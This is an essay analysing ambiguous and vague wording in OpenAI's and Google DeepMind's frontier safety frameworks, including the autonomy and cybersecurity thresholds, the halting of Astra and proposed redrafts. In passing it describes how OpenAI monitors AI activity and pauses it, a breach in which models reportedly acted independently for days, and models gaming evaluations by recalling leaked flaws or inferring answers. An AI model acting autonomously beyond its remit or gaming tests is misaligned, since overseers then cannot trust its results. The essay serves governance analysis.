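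The Midas Project made three complaints. It claimed that the framework required the safeguards and that OpenAI did not appear to have them in place before releasing the model. It also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Finally, it said that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Gallagher also points to a tension within the system card in the project's own account, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. OpenAI writes in the card's introduction that it is activating the safeguards associated with High cybersecurity capability, and only much later explains why it left some of them out.

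Others denied that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me" and suggested that OpenAI was avoiding an admission that it had not followed its plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, also found the passage unambiguous and thought the unconditional rule was the better policy anyway. According to Gallagher, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also found the wording unambiguous.

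These critics are probably right about which reading is more natural, but a clause with one more natural reading can still be ambiguous. Their suspicion about OpenAI's motives does not require the clause to be unambiguous, because a company can write an ambiguous clause and then pick the convenient meaning after seeing the facts. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI had the conditional rule in mind in April 2025 or settled on it when GPT-5.3-Codex was nearly ready. The complaint that OpenAI should have clarified the rule earlier holds on either reading, because the forum post had pointed out the problem in public.

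### The missing test for autonomy

Accepting OpenAI's reading of the wording would not have settled the dispute. On the conditional reading, somebody has to determine whether a model has long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had neither robust evaluations nor a threshold for this capability. It relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests how well a model completes tasks in a computer's command line. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on version 2.0 of that test, compared with 64% for its predecessor. Without a threshold, nobody could say whether 77.3% was a sign of long-range autonomy.

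Other evidence in the system card was mixed. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model produce new results on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours of analysis. OpenAI thought the model's performance in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". But the model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security lab Irregular gave it. In Irregular's tests, it also tended to ask for hints or give up, contrary to its instructions. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is demanding, since it includes deceiving people where an attack requires it, so the model may well not have met it.

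But OpenAI treated uncertainty about cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It classed the model as High in cybersecurity because it could not rule out that level of capability. For autonomy, it relied on the lack of evidence so far that the model had the capability. Mowshowitz argues that the cautious approach should apply to both, so OpenAI would have needed the safeguards even on its own reading. Nothing in v2 clearly requires this, since it does not specify what to do when a research category lacks a test. A drafter has to fill that gap in the rule separately from removing the ambiguity.

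### Events after February

No official finding on the complaint appears to have become public by early December 2026. In February, the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

The Hugging Face breach in July revived the argument. The models involved, including the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, reportedly operated independently for days. OpenAI was treating GPT-5.6 as High in cybersecurity. Johnston told Nolan that the model responsible clearly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were now. If he was right about the autonomy, both readings led to the same result in this case, and OpenAI's February clarification had made its position harder to defend. Ambiguity gives a developer less latitude once it has publicly chosen one reading, because it cannot easily switch to the other when the facts change. OpenAI could still have argued,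 separately, that a model under test was not in "large-scale internal deployment".

OpenAI tightened its monitoring. It explained in August that it had previously concentrated on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. Under the new rules, the monitoring system should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert suggests a serious breach and staff cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they should pause the activity. The rules cover every model at least as capable as Sol, regardless of any finding of long-range autonomy.

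The disputed row has not changed, and in late September OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices for training. Ten months after the promise to make the condition more explicit, the clarification is still a note in one model's system card.

### Redrafting the row

The simplest remedy for an ambiguity of layout is to state each condition beside the duty it limits. If there are several conditions, the drafter should number them and say whether all must hold or just one. The drafter should also replace words such as "this" and "a model" with a name or a definition wherever a reader could take them in two ways. In a table, it also helps to state which columns create duties and which only explain them.

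Under the unconditional reading, the entry in the safeguards column could become:

> Before OpenAI deploys a model with High cybersecurity capability internally on a large scale, it must have safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard. This applies whether or not the model has Long-range Autonomy.

Under the conditional reading, it could become:

> Before OpenAI deploys a model internally on a large scale, this row requires it to have safeguards against misalignment that meet the High standard only if the model has both (1) High cybersecurity capability and (2) Long-range Autonomy as defined in Section 2.3.

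Both versions replace "for large-scale internal deployment" with "before", so it is clear when the safeguards have to be ready. The words "this row" keep the conditional version from cancelling any duty under the Long-range Autonomy row. That row needs a separate fix, which is to change "a model" to "a model with Long-range Autonomy" if that is what OpenAI means.

A truth table can check whether a redraft has worked. It lists every combination of conditions and shows what the rule requires in each. The American legal scholar Layman Allen brought this kind of logic to legal drafting in "Symbolic Logic: A Razor-Edged Tool for Drafting and Interpreting Legal Documents" (1957). Allen proposed splitting a legal sentence into its component statements and joining them again with connectives that each have one fixed meaning. The disputed row has three conditions and therefore eight combinations.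 Neither reading requires anything from this entry without a large-scale internal deployment, which leaves four to compare:

| High cybersecurity capability | Long-range autonomy | Unconditional reading | Conditional reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Safeguards required | Safeguards required |
| Yes | No | Safeguards required | Not required |
| No | Yes | Not required | Not required |
| No | No | Not required | Not required |

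The readings differ only in the second line, where OpenAI placed GPT-5.3-Codex. A drafter filling in this table in April 2025 would have had to decide what to write in that line.

The method also catches a common problem with "if" and "when". A rule that safeguards are necessary when two conditions hold does not strictly imply that they are unnecessary otherwise. In its clarification, OpenAI says that safeguards "are needed when" High cyber capability occurs together with long-range autonomy. The surrounding sentences make clear that OpenAI meant "only when", but anyone copying the sentence into a new framework should add "only".

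A truth table does not reveal an ambiguous word, because the same word appears at the top of a column whichever meaning is intended. It also doesn't help with the missing autonomy test, where the drafter doesn't know whether to write "yes" or "no". One solution is to change condition (2) to "OpenAI has not ruled out that the model has Long-range Autonomy". This would be a third rule, stricter than the conditional reading and more lenient than the unconditional one. It would also match how OpenAI treated the model's cybersecurity capability. "Large-scale" is still vague and "safeguards" is still general in all three versions.

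### What it costs to choose

Removing an ambiguity usually takes little effort. The drafter normally had only one of the meanings in mind, so stating that meaning removes no flexibility anyone planned to use. The repair is often a few words long and does not require a new test or a prediction about future models.

A clearly worded duty may be expensive to meet. OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. A company that chose the unconditional rule might have to pay for something similar, while one that chose the conditional rule would have to defend it in public. Clear wording also makes a breach easier to prove. Mowshowitz, who was sure that OpenAI had broken its framework, conceded that penalising the company meant punishing it for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them. A developer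 may therefore prefer to leave an ambiguity in place, which gives outsiders a reason to want it removed.

Removing an ambiguity is much harder when several parties have to accept the text and could not agree on either reading if it were stated openly. The best-known example is United Nations Security Council Resolution 242, adopted unanimously in November 1967, five months after the Six-Day War. The English text calls for the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict", with neither "all" nor "the" before "territories". A plural without an article can mean every member of a group, as in "staff must return keys issued last year", or only some, as in "the museum returned paintings looted in the war". Israel maintained that the resolution left the extent of the withdrawal to negotiation. Arab governments took it to mean all the territories, and could point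 to the French version, "des territoires occupés", and to the preamble, which rejects the acquisition of territory by war.

The omission was deliberate. Several governments had pressed for wording that covered all the territories, but the British sponsors kept the text unchanged. Choosing either meaning would probably have prevented a unanimous vote in the Council. The resolution gave later negotiators a common starting point, including in the 1978 Camp David Accords between Egypt and Israel. But the ambiguity only postponed the disagreement over the territories, and diplomats and lawyers were still arguing about the missing article decades later.

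This defence rarely fits a safety framework, because one company writes it and can decide what it means. It fits better where companies or governments negotiate a joint text, as they did for the commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024. A company's safety and product teams could also accept the same sentence because each understood it differently, although there is no evidence that this explains the row in v2. A company in that position can publish the disagreement instead. It could write that it has not yet decided whether the duty applies to models without long-range autonomy, and give a date by which it will decide.

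## Vagueness and how to narrow it

A drafter can remove an ambiguity by choosing one reading, but can usually only narrow vagueness. Some cases will probably stay doubtful whatever replaces a word like "many" or "substantial". The practical aim is to reduce their number and decide in advance how to treat those that remain.

### Small steps, several criteria and blurred edges

The argument about bald tyres is a version of the sorites paradox, which takes its name from the Greek word for a heap because the classic example is about how many grains of sand make a heap. The same argument applies to OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold, which a model can reach by developing exploits for "many" hardened systems. One system is not many. If *n* systems are not many, then *n* + 1 systems are not many either. Repeating that step enough times leads to the conclusion that a thousand systems are not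 many.

A developer can make this mistake without noticing by comparing each new model only with the last. If the last was below the threshold and the new one is only slightly better, the developer may conclude that the new one is below it too. A fixed point of comparison helps prevent this. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to comparing a new version of a model with the last one that went through a full capability assessment, so a series of small improvements can add up to a reason for another assessment.

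"Many" is vague in degree, because it is unclear how far along a single scale a case has to be. "Hardened" is vague because it is unclear how many criteria a system has to meet, even if each criterion is perfectly sharp. A system can be hardened through recent security updates, isolation of its parts, protection of its memory or constant monitoring, and many systems have some of these but not others. The philosopher William Alston used "religion" as an example of this kind of vagueness in *Philosophy of Language* (1964), since some traditions have rituals and a moral code but no gods.

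A term that is vague in degree needs a cut-off, while a term with several criteria needs a list and a rule for combining them, such as "all of these" or "any three". Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has moved from the first type of term towards the second. In version 3.0 (2025), a model that reached a threshold for AI research needed safeguards before "large scale internal deployment". In version 3.1 the phrase is "high-risk internal deployment". A drafter could put a number on "large scale", for example by counting the copies of a model in use. "High-risk" may be closer to what matters, since a small deployment with access to sensitive systems can be dangerous, but it depends on several factors and is harder for an outsider to check.

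The borderline zone has no sharp edges either, which philosophers call higher-order vagueness. In the restaurant that admits no young children in the evening, there is no birthday on which a child stops being a borderline case. Adding a middle category therefore replaces one blurred line with two, but it can still be useful. DeepMind's version 3.1 introduces "Tracked Capability Levels", which sit below its main thresholds and call for proportionate safeguards. A mistake near the upper line is then less serious, because a model just below it may already have some safeguards.

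### Whether the theory of vagueness matters

Philosophers disagree about what is wrong with the sorites argument, and Silk asks whether lawyers need to care. He compares two theories. Epistemicists, such as Timothy Williamson, hold that every vague word has an exact boundary that nobody can know. On their view, "not many" becomes "many" at a precise number of systems, so the second premise is false at that number. Scott Soames defends the other theory, that the rules of language leave a vague word undefined for borderline cases and a speaker may draw the line on either side of them.

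Soames thinks the choice matters. In his example of a park that bans vehicles, whether a judge should allow skateboards depends on the ban's purpose. If "vehicle" is undefined for skateboards, the judge can follow that purpose. But if the word has a hidden boundary, as epistemicism holds, the judge has to estimate which side skateboards are on. They are more like cars than like clear non-vehicles, so the judge would have to ban them whatever the purpose was. Soames concludes that epistemicism cannot explain why lawmakers use vague words to leave hard cases to later judges.

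Silk replies that, for epistemicists, the boundary depends on how people use a word, which may include their purposes in using it. If lawmakers wrote "vehicle" to reduce overcrowding, that is evidence that their word covers skateboards. He makes a similar reply to Endicott, who argues that a vague law would always have a right answer if epistemicism were true. The law could permit a judge to decide either way when nobody can know where the boundary is, so there might be no single verdict the judge has to reach.

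Silk's conclusion holds for most of the work of drafting safety frameworks. On either theory, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group cannot find out by further experiment whether a precisely measured amount of help to novices in biology is "meaningful". The group has to decide, and the drafter can help by stating the threshold's purpose and which way to decide in doubtful cases.

However, Silk's reply to Endicott depends on what he calls a "toy" rule, which permits either decision. If the rule instead required the more probable answer, the two theories could still lead to different results, because only epistemicists think that a borderline case has an answer to estimate. The choice of theory matters little once a text contains a rule for doubtful cases, but Preparedness Framework v2 (15 April 2025) has no such general rule.

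### DeepMind's missing baseline

One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research used to refer to AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". DeepMind later removed "(e.g. 2x)" and replaced "2020–2024 rates" with "historical rates".

To see the effect of this edit, a reader can map the borderline zone by marking a clear case and a clear non-case on a scale, then working inwards from both until the answer becomes doubtful. As an invented example, suppose AI progressed at a rate of 1.0 in 2020–2024 and at 1.5 since then. The table shows what happens if AI models then raise the rate further.

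| New rate | Compared with 2020–2024 | Compared with the years since | Old wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.6x | 1.07x | Doubtful | Doubtful on the older baseline, not met on the newer one |
| 2.4 | 2.4x | 1.6x | Met | Met on the older baseline, doubtful on the newer one |
| 3.3 | 3.3x | 2.2x | Met | Probably met on either baseline |

The old wording was still vague, because "e.g." makes a doubling an example of substantial acceleration, not the minimum. But it limited the borderline cases to increases smaller than a doubling, so nobody could deny that a rate of 2.4 was enough. The edit removed that limit and also left the baseline unspecified, which is a separate problem. As with the unstated "frontier" in OpenAI's coverage rule, the reader does not know which of several definite comparisons to make. If "2x" were restored without the years, a rate of 2.4 would be at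 least double one baseline but less than double the other.

An unspecified baseline can also move. If "historical" means the previous year, and progress speeds up by 40% every year, the rate goes from 1.0 to 1.4, 1.96, 2.74 and 3.84. The rate never doubles within a year, but after four years it is almost four times its starting level.

The years 2020–2024 become less relevant as a baseline over time, and progress could double because companies spend more on computing power, without AI having done any of the research. These are reasons to drop the old baseline, but DeepMind could have dealt with them by naming newer years. OpenAI's v2 shows that such a threshold can keep its anchors. A model can reach the Critical level of AI self-improvement by causing a "generational" improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example is an improvement like that from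 o1 to o3 in four weeks. The pace must also last for "several months". "Generational" and "several" are vague, but a reader knows which year to compare with and how much faster progress must be.

The latest known version of DeepMind's framework is 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the update, dates the earlier versions to May 2024, February 2025 and September 2025. That makes four versions, which matches Zhu's count. According to the review, version 3.1 was the first published without a press release. The thresholds for AI research are now in Section 3.2.2, which contains the current wording to cite.

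The baseline matters all the more because Google DeepMind says in version 3.1 that it may use information about its own progress, alongside tests, to judge whether AI research has sped up. Its reason is that it does not expect other groups to put significantly more effort into this research than it does. It also acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The review criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with limited outside accountability. An outsider who knew the baseline and the multiple could at least ask DeepMind for the two rates.

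### How OpenAI decided that Astra was Critical

OpenAI's Critical cybersecurity threshold has no numbers. A model can reach it either by producing exploits for "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention or by producing novel attacks on hardened targets. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments in early August, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the threshold. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had.

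OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model two days later, describes the main evidence. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas or steer the research. After 29 hours, Astra found a way to run its own code outside the browser's protective sandbox. The experts then found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version and asked Astra to adapt its attack, which it did after another 12 hours. On the operating system, Astra turned an ordinary user's access into full control in less than 12 hours.

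These results do not clearly satisfy every word of the first route. Two products, a browser and an operating system, are hardly "many", although both run on a great many machines. "Without human intervention" is borderline in the browser test because people noticed the missing protections and gave Astra a second instruction. Outside testing by the security lab Irregular also cast doubt on whether the results satisfy "hardened". Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

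The second route does not use the word "many", and Astra may well have qualified that way. OpenAI did not specify which route it relied on, but it summarized the finding in terms of the first, writing that Astra can exploit unknown flaws "across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step". This is an easier standard than the original because it omits "critical" and allows some human involvement.

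OpenAI therefore chose caution on several doubtful points, which is to its credit. But another company with the same results could have argued, with about as much support from the wording, that two products are not many and that Irregular had found no success against fully hardened targets.

### What OpenAI had to halt

For a Critical model, the table in v2 requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September show what it stopped:

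| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's assessment | Stopped | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August | Could not rule out Critical | Astra work that did not meet new security controls | Astra work that met them |
| 18 August | Unchanged | The largest planned training run and many Astra workloads | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| 28 August | Unchanged | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run, which restarted |
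| 1 September | Critical | Some smaller experimental runs | The large run and preparations for release |

The two-week pause also covered some of Astra's training. On 18 August, OpenAI said that both the Hugging Face incident and the findings about Astra had made the work on safeguards more urgent. On 1 September, it said the pause had followed the incident. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI was carrying out the instruction to halt.

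"Halt" is not vague, and ordinarily means stopping altogether. When the first restrictions became public, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company would slow down Astra's development "as required by" the framework, but the framework requires a halt. Twelve days later, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping. If the duty applied throughout August and covered all training of Astra, OpenAI did not meet it.

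But each of those conditions can be disputed. The threshold describes what a model can do, which suggests that the duty begins when the model has the capability, whether or not OpenAI has confirmed it. OpenAI could answer that v2 sets out a procedure for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and that this procedure ended only around 1 September. v2 does not list "cannot rule out" as a trigger for the halt. Astra may also have improved during August, so the September finding does not prove that it was already Critical on 7 August.

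"Further development" is just as uncertain. OpenAI held back larger training runs for future versions of Astra, and those runs could count as developing either Astra or its successors. Testing safeguards on the model could also count as development, but a halt that covered such tests would block work OpenAI needs to do to end the halt. OpenAI sensibly moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, but v2 contains no exception for that work.

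The halt also ends once OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, even if it has yet to build them. A separate passage requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, so OpenAI could not just write a plan and carry on. The company restarted the large run after introducing new safety and security requirements, and could argue that it had specified a Critical standard by then. This is its best defence for the restart, but it does not cover the smaller training runs earlier in August. For those, OpenAI has to argue that the duty had not yet begun or did not apply to them.

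A number in the threshold would not have resolved these doubts. The drafter would have to state which event starts the halt, which activities it covers and what ends it. For example:

> From the day OpenAI concludes that it cannot rule out Critical capability, it will stop all training of the model and of any model built from it. It may continue work whose only purpose is to test or improve safeguards. Training may resume when the Safety Advisory Group has confirmed in writing that the safeguards required at the Critical level are working.

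This version would have stopped the smaller training runs that went ahead in August, unless they served only to test or improve safeguards. A company may not want to promise that much, but readers could tell what it had promised.

### Replacing words with numbers

The most obvious remedy for vagueness of degree is a number. OpenAI could rewrite the first route to the Critical threshold like this:

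> The model develops working exploits for at least three of the ten systems on the current test list. Each system must be the latest public release with its standard protections switched on. Nobody may help the model after the first instruction.

This rule replaces "many" with three out of ten and gives "hardened" a checkable meaning. It also shows how arbitrary a sharp rule can be. Astra's first success against the browser would not count because some protections were missing, nor would the second, because the experts had given a new instruction. Those would be odd reasons to treat the browser as safe from Astra. There is also no good reason to set the threshold for Critical at three systems rather than two.

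A developer can also influence the result without breaking the rule, such as by listing unusually hard systems or limiting the time. A 24-hour limit would have made the browser test a failure. OpenAI could reduce this problem by letting an outside body choose the systems and the time limit. But outsiders cannot check a list that has to stay secret, and OpenAI withheld the names of the products that Astra broke into because some might still have the flaws.

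### Proxy tests

Nobody can directly measure whether a model would help a terrorist make a biological weapon, so developers use proxy tests, which measure something related that is safer to test. OpenAI calls the scores it sets in advance for these tests "indicative thresholds". For High capability in biology, it used four tests of laboratory knowledge, and Astra passed the threshold on three of them. On three of the four tests, the threshold is the score that only the best fifth of human experts reached. The best tenth would also be a reasonable choice, and neither threshold shows how much help a novice would get.

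Even a precise score depends on decisions about how to grade the answers. On a test of practical know-how with a threshold of 80%, Astra scored 63.33% because it refused to answer many questions. OpenAI then counted the refusals as correct answers, since someone might find a way around the refusals, and the score rose to 90%.

The thresholds are less certain for Critical capability, where OpenAI has less experience. In one test, a model predicts how mutations change the behaviour of a human protein. OpenAI calls setting a threshold for this test "difficult". It provisionally chose 0.60, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.40. The protein is not a biological threat, so a model that reached the threshold might still be unable to design one.

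Proxy tests also become less useful over time. OpenAI retired two of the cybersecurity tests it had used for the High level because models had become too good at them for the scores to be informative. Astra scored 100% on a third-party test of turning known flaws into attacks, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and got in by recalling a different one. During a biology test that OpenAI has since retired, early versions of the model inferred from a setting's name that each question had only one correct answer.

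For these reasons a proxy works better as a reason to investigate than as the definition of the threshold. Both companies use proxies this way. In v2, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the scores with other evidence. DeepMind has "alert thresholds" that should give a warning before a model reaches the real threshold. The drawback is that the next stage again depends on judgement. In version 3.1, DeepMind may update an alert threshold if it finds that a model has set off the alert but is still far from the real threshold, and that the risks are acceptable. That is reasonable if the alert threshold was too sensitive, but a developer could also keep moving it as its models improve. Publishing each change with its reason would let readers tell the difference.

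### Examples on both sides of the line

Examples are easier to give than numbers, and they often suit terms with several criteria because a reader can compare a whole case with the example without weighting each criterion. In v2, for instance, OpenAI explains a "highly dangerous novel threat" in biology by comparing it to a new agent in the most dangerous class used by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

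A single example fixes only one end of the borderline zone. Readers could tell from DeepMind's "e.g. 2x" that a doubling was enough, but not whether an increase of 50% was too little. A drafter should add an example that clearly doesn't count, and preferably a close case with the reason for its classification. OpenAI could now draw such examples from its own models, since it classed GPT-5.6 Sol as High and Astra as Critical and has published results for both on several of the same tests. If the next version of the framework named these models as examples, OpenAI would find it difficult to class a model with Astra's abilities as only High.

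The main drawback of examples is that they become outdated. Protections that make a browser "hardened" in 2026 may be ordinary in 2028. Readers may also treat an example as the minimum and assume that anything less dramatic doesn't count.

### Deciding who bears the doubt

A rule about doubt settles which way to decide cases near a boundary without moving the boundary. OpenAI acted this way when it tightened controls on Astra because it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It also treated the model as High in biology as a precaution, while noting that further laboratory studies might change that conclusion. But it concluded that Astra did not need to be treated as Critical in biology because the model was below the indicative threshold on all four current tests. OpenAI had introduced three of those tests with this model and regarded their thresholds as preliminary. A strict rule about doubt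 would have required it to explain why these results were enough to rule out Critical capability.

The phrase "cannot rule out" fits doubt about the evidence better than doubt about the meaning of a word. If OpenAI knew everything about a model and it was still a borderline case, an epistemicist would accept that nobody could rule out that the model was over the line. Somebody who thinks the word is undefined for such cases could argue that OpenAI had ruled it out, because the model did not definitely meet the description. The drafter can avoid the dispute by covering both kinds of doubt:

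> OpenAI will treat a model as Critical unless the Safety Advisory Group has shown that it is clearly below the threshold. This applies whether the doubt is about the test results or the meaning of the threshold.

"Clearly below" has borderline cases of its own, a problem known as higher-order vagueness. Disputes therefore shift to less capable models, where wrongly letting work continue is likely to do less harm.

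The opposite mistake, restricting a model that is actually below the threshold, becomes more common and can be expensive. OpenAI reported in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. If tests improve more slowly than models, the company may be unable to show that any new model is clearly below the threshold, and the restrictions would then apply to all of them. The developer would at least have a reason to pay for better tests, since good evidence would be the only way to avoid the restrictions. Under a rule that imposes restrictions only after proof of danger, a developer that tests less has less evidence that would require it to act.

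## Generality and when to specify more

A word can cover many different things without having any doubtful cases, and then cut-offs and rules about doubt do not help. Suppose a developer with a safety council, a compliance committee and a board committee promises that a governance body will review every release. Each of the three clearly counts as a governance body, so the developer may choose any of them, but a release that nobody reviewed plainly breaks the promise. The developer usually makes this choice before the review, because it must send the release to a particular body. With a vague promise of "a thorough review", people are more likely to argue afterwards about whether the review was good enough.

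Generality and vagueness can occur separately. "Any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations" covers chatbots, image generators and robot controllers, but has a sharp boundary. "The chief safety officer will respond promptly" picks out one person, but nobody can say exactly when a response stops being prompt. Most ordinary words are both general and vague, which is presumably one reason why people confuse the two, as Lanius suggests in *Has Vagueness Really No Function in Law?*

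### Sorensen's argument

A drafter who confuses vagueness with generality may keep a vague word for benefits that a general one would provide. The philosopher Roy Sorensen, in *Vagueness Has No Function in Law* (2001), argues that people who praise vagueness in law make this kind of mistake when they say, for example, that it lets a statute cover many situations and lets later officials adapt it to the facts. Sorensen attributes the wide coverage to generality and the adaptability to relative borderline cases, which are unclear only until somebody investigates them. A judge who is unsure whether a document is relevant to a trial, for instance, may settle the question by studying it more closely. An absolute borderline case stays doubtful however closely the judge studies it, and only absolute cases make a word vague in the strict sense.

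Lanius reduces Sorensen's main argument to two premises: vagueness is ignorance, and ignorance has no relevant function in law. Sorensen, an epistemicist, sees no point in leaving an absolute borderline case to a later official, who cannot find the hidden answer either.

Sorensen's test case is *Brown v. Board of Education*. The United States Supreme Court ruled against racially segregated public schools in 1954, and a year later it ordered desegregation "with all deliberate speed". The Court did not know how long desegregation would take. Sorensen argues that the phrase was useful because later courts could gather facts about each school district and decide the relative borderline cases one by one. He treats the absolute borderline cases it also created as an unwanted by-product.

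He also argues that absolute cases force judges to lie, because they have to announce a verdict they have no grounds to believe. Lanius replies that a verdict settles the position of the parties and sometimes makes new law, as well as reporting what the law already was, so a judge can sincerely give reasons for it. The same applies to a safety board that has to classify a borderline model. The board misleads readers only if it presents its decision as something the tests proved.

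### Whether the replies succeed

Lanius argues that the Court wanted to leave some questions open, not just postpone the answers. A sharp deadline would have let reluctant districts take all the time it allowed, while a vague one left them unsure how much delay was safe. This is a benefit of vagueness itself, but *Brown* is weak evidence that it works in practice. Ten years later, only about 2% of Black children in the South attended school with white children.

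Lanius shows that vagueness can delegate power, but goes too far in claiming that only absolute borderline cases do so effectively. A general order can also delegate power. The Court could have let each district choose any of four approved plans, which would have given districts a real choice without creating any borderline cases.

Hrafn Asgeirsson's reply, as Lanius reports it, is more convincing. In an absolute borderline case, the official stops asking whether something *is* a vehicle, for example, and asks whether it *should count* as one. The official, who has the particular case in front of them, may answer that question better or with less effort than the lawmaker, even if there was never a fact to discover.

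The legal philosopher Timothy Endicott offers a different defence. Endicott (1997), a doctoral thesis, had already argued that nobody can eliminate vagueness from law. "The Value of Vagueness" (2005) adds that lawmakers can have good reasons to want it, because a precise rule may be arbitrary. For example, if a law against neglecting children were replaced by one that fixed an age below which no child may be left alone, the new law would condemn some sensible parents and clear some careless ones. Sorensen could answer that the benefit of the vaguer law comes from the breadth of "neglect" and the absence of a bad cut-off, and that the borderline cases are only an unwanted side effect. That may be right philosophically, but a drafter who wants to avoid the bad cut-off has to accept the borderline cases, so the distinction makes little difference to the choice of words.

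Endicott's defence is strongest for words with several dimensions, such as "neglect", which no single number could replace. Andrei Marmor, writing on the varieties of vagueness in law, treats these words separately from words like "tall" because no common scale can rank the considerations they combine.

Soames also values vague laws for leaving hard cases to later officials, but adds in *Vagueness Inconsistency Interpretation* (2023) that the police, agencies and courts should be able to state and justify the principles they use if challenged. Safety frameworks often lack this condition. A developer that writes a vague clause usually decides for itself how to apply it, unlike a legislature, which mostly leaves that decision to other people.

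Sorensen's conclusion is therefore too strong, but he gives drafters a good reason to ask whether a general term with clear limits would serve the same purpose as a vague one. If a developer only wants the freedom to choose between three councils, it can write "one of these three councils" instead of "a suitable council".

### How often the choice recurs and who will know more

Lanius's later book, *Strategic Indeterminacy in the Law* (2019), examines how drafters of legal texts use indeterminate wording for their own purposes. In the earlier article, he names two benefits of vagueness for lawmakers: they spend less time and effort on decisions, and they can delegate power. Both can also explain why a developer chooses a general term. A broad clause saves the time needed to agree on one option, and it leaves the choice to staff who will know more about the model. It also makes it harder to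 show that the developer has broken its commitment. Readers usually cannot tell from the text which of these reasons mattered.

"Rules Versus Standards: An Economic Analysis" (1992), by the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow, offers a way to judge whether the breadth is worthwhile. Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is settled. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule because lawmakers settle its content before anybody drives, whereas a ban on driving at excessive speed is a standard because a court settles much of its content afterwards. Rules take more work to write, but standards take more work to use, since drivers have to predict what a court will decide and courts have to work it out each time. It therefore makes sense to write a rule when similar cases come up often.

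Kaplow's standards are not the same as general terms. "Excessive speed" is vague, whereas a promise of review by "a governance body" needs no later ruling on what counts as one. But a similar comparison works for generality. Suppose a choice will come up *n* times before the next revision of the framework. Settling it in the text costs *F*. Doing so saves *c* each time, because nobody has to make the choice again, but it also costs *e* each time, because a choice made early may suit the case less well. Leaving aside other effects, it pays to specify in advance if

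*n*(*c* − *e*) > *F*

Suppose senior staff need ten days to agree on one reviewing body, while choosing a body for each release takes two days. If a fixed choice causes half a day of extra trouble per release, naming the body saves 15 days over ten releases, which is more than the ten days spent agreeing on it. Over five releases it saves only 7.5 days, which is less. But if staff will know much more later, the extra trouble per release (*e*) may be larger than the time needed to choose a body for each release (*c*). Each further release then adds to the loss, so specifying in advance is a mistake however often the choice recurs.

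It makes sense for a developer to name a reviewer early, because it already knows its own committees and needs a reviewer for every major release. It makes less sense to specify now the best safeguard for a model two generations away. A yearly review of the commitments also limits the damage from a bad choice, since the developer can correct it in the next version.

The calculation leaves out the effect on people who read the framework. If the text does not identify the reviewer, every regulator and journalist has to find out separately who it is, and the developer does none of that work. A developer that considers only the consequences for itself will therefore specify too little.

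### DeepMind's three councils

Google DeepMind's framework became more general when it stopped naming possible reviewers. In version 2.0 (4 February 2025), Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that once a model reached an alert threshold, the response plan would go for review and approval to "appropriate corporate governance bodies such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published on 22 September, names none of these councils and leaves "the appropriate governance function" to decide whether a safety case is adequate. A safety case is an argument, which others can assess, that severe risks have fallen to an appropriate level.

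Zhu describes this as three named councils becoming an "appropriate governance function", but the names and the new phrase come from different clauses. Version 2.0 already left the judgement of safety cases to an unnamed "appropriate corporate governance body". It named the councils in a clause about response plans, and version 3.0 does not require anybody to approve those plans. DeepMind therefore removed the approval requirement along with the names. If it had deleted only the names, an unapproved response plan would still have broken the commitment.

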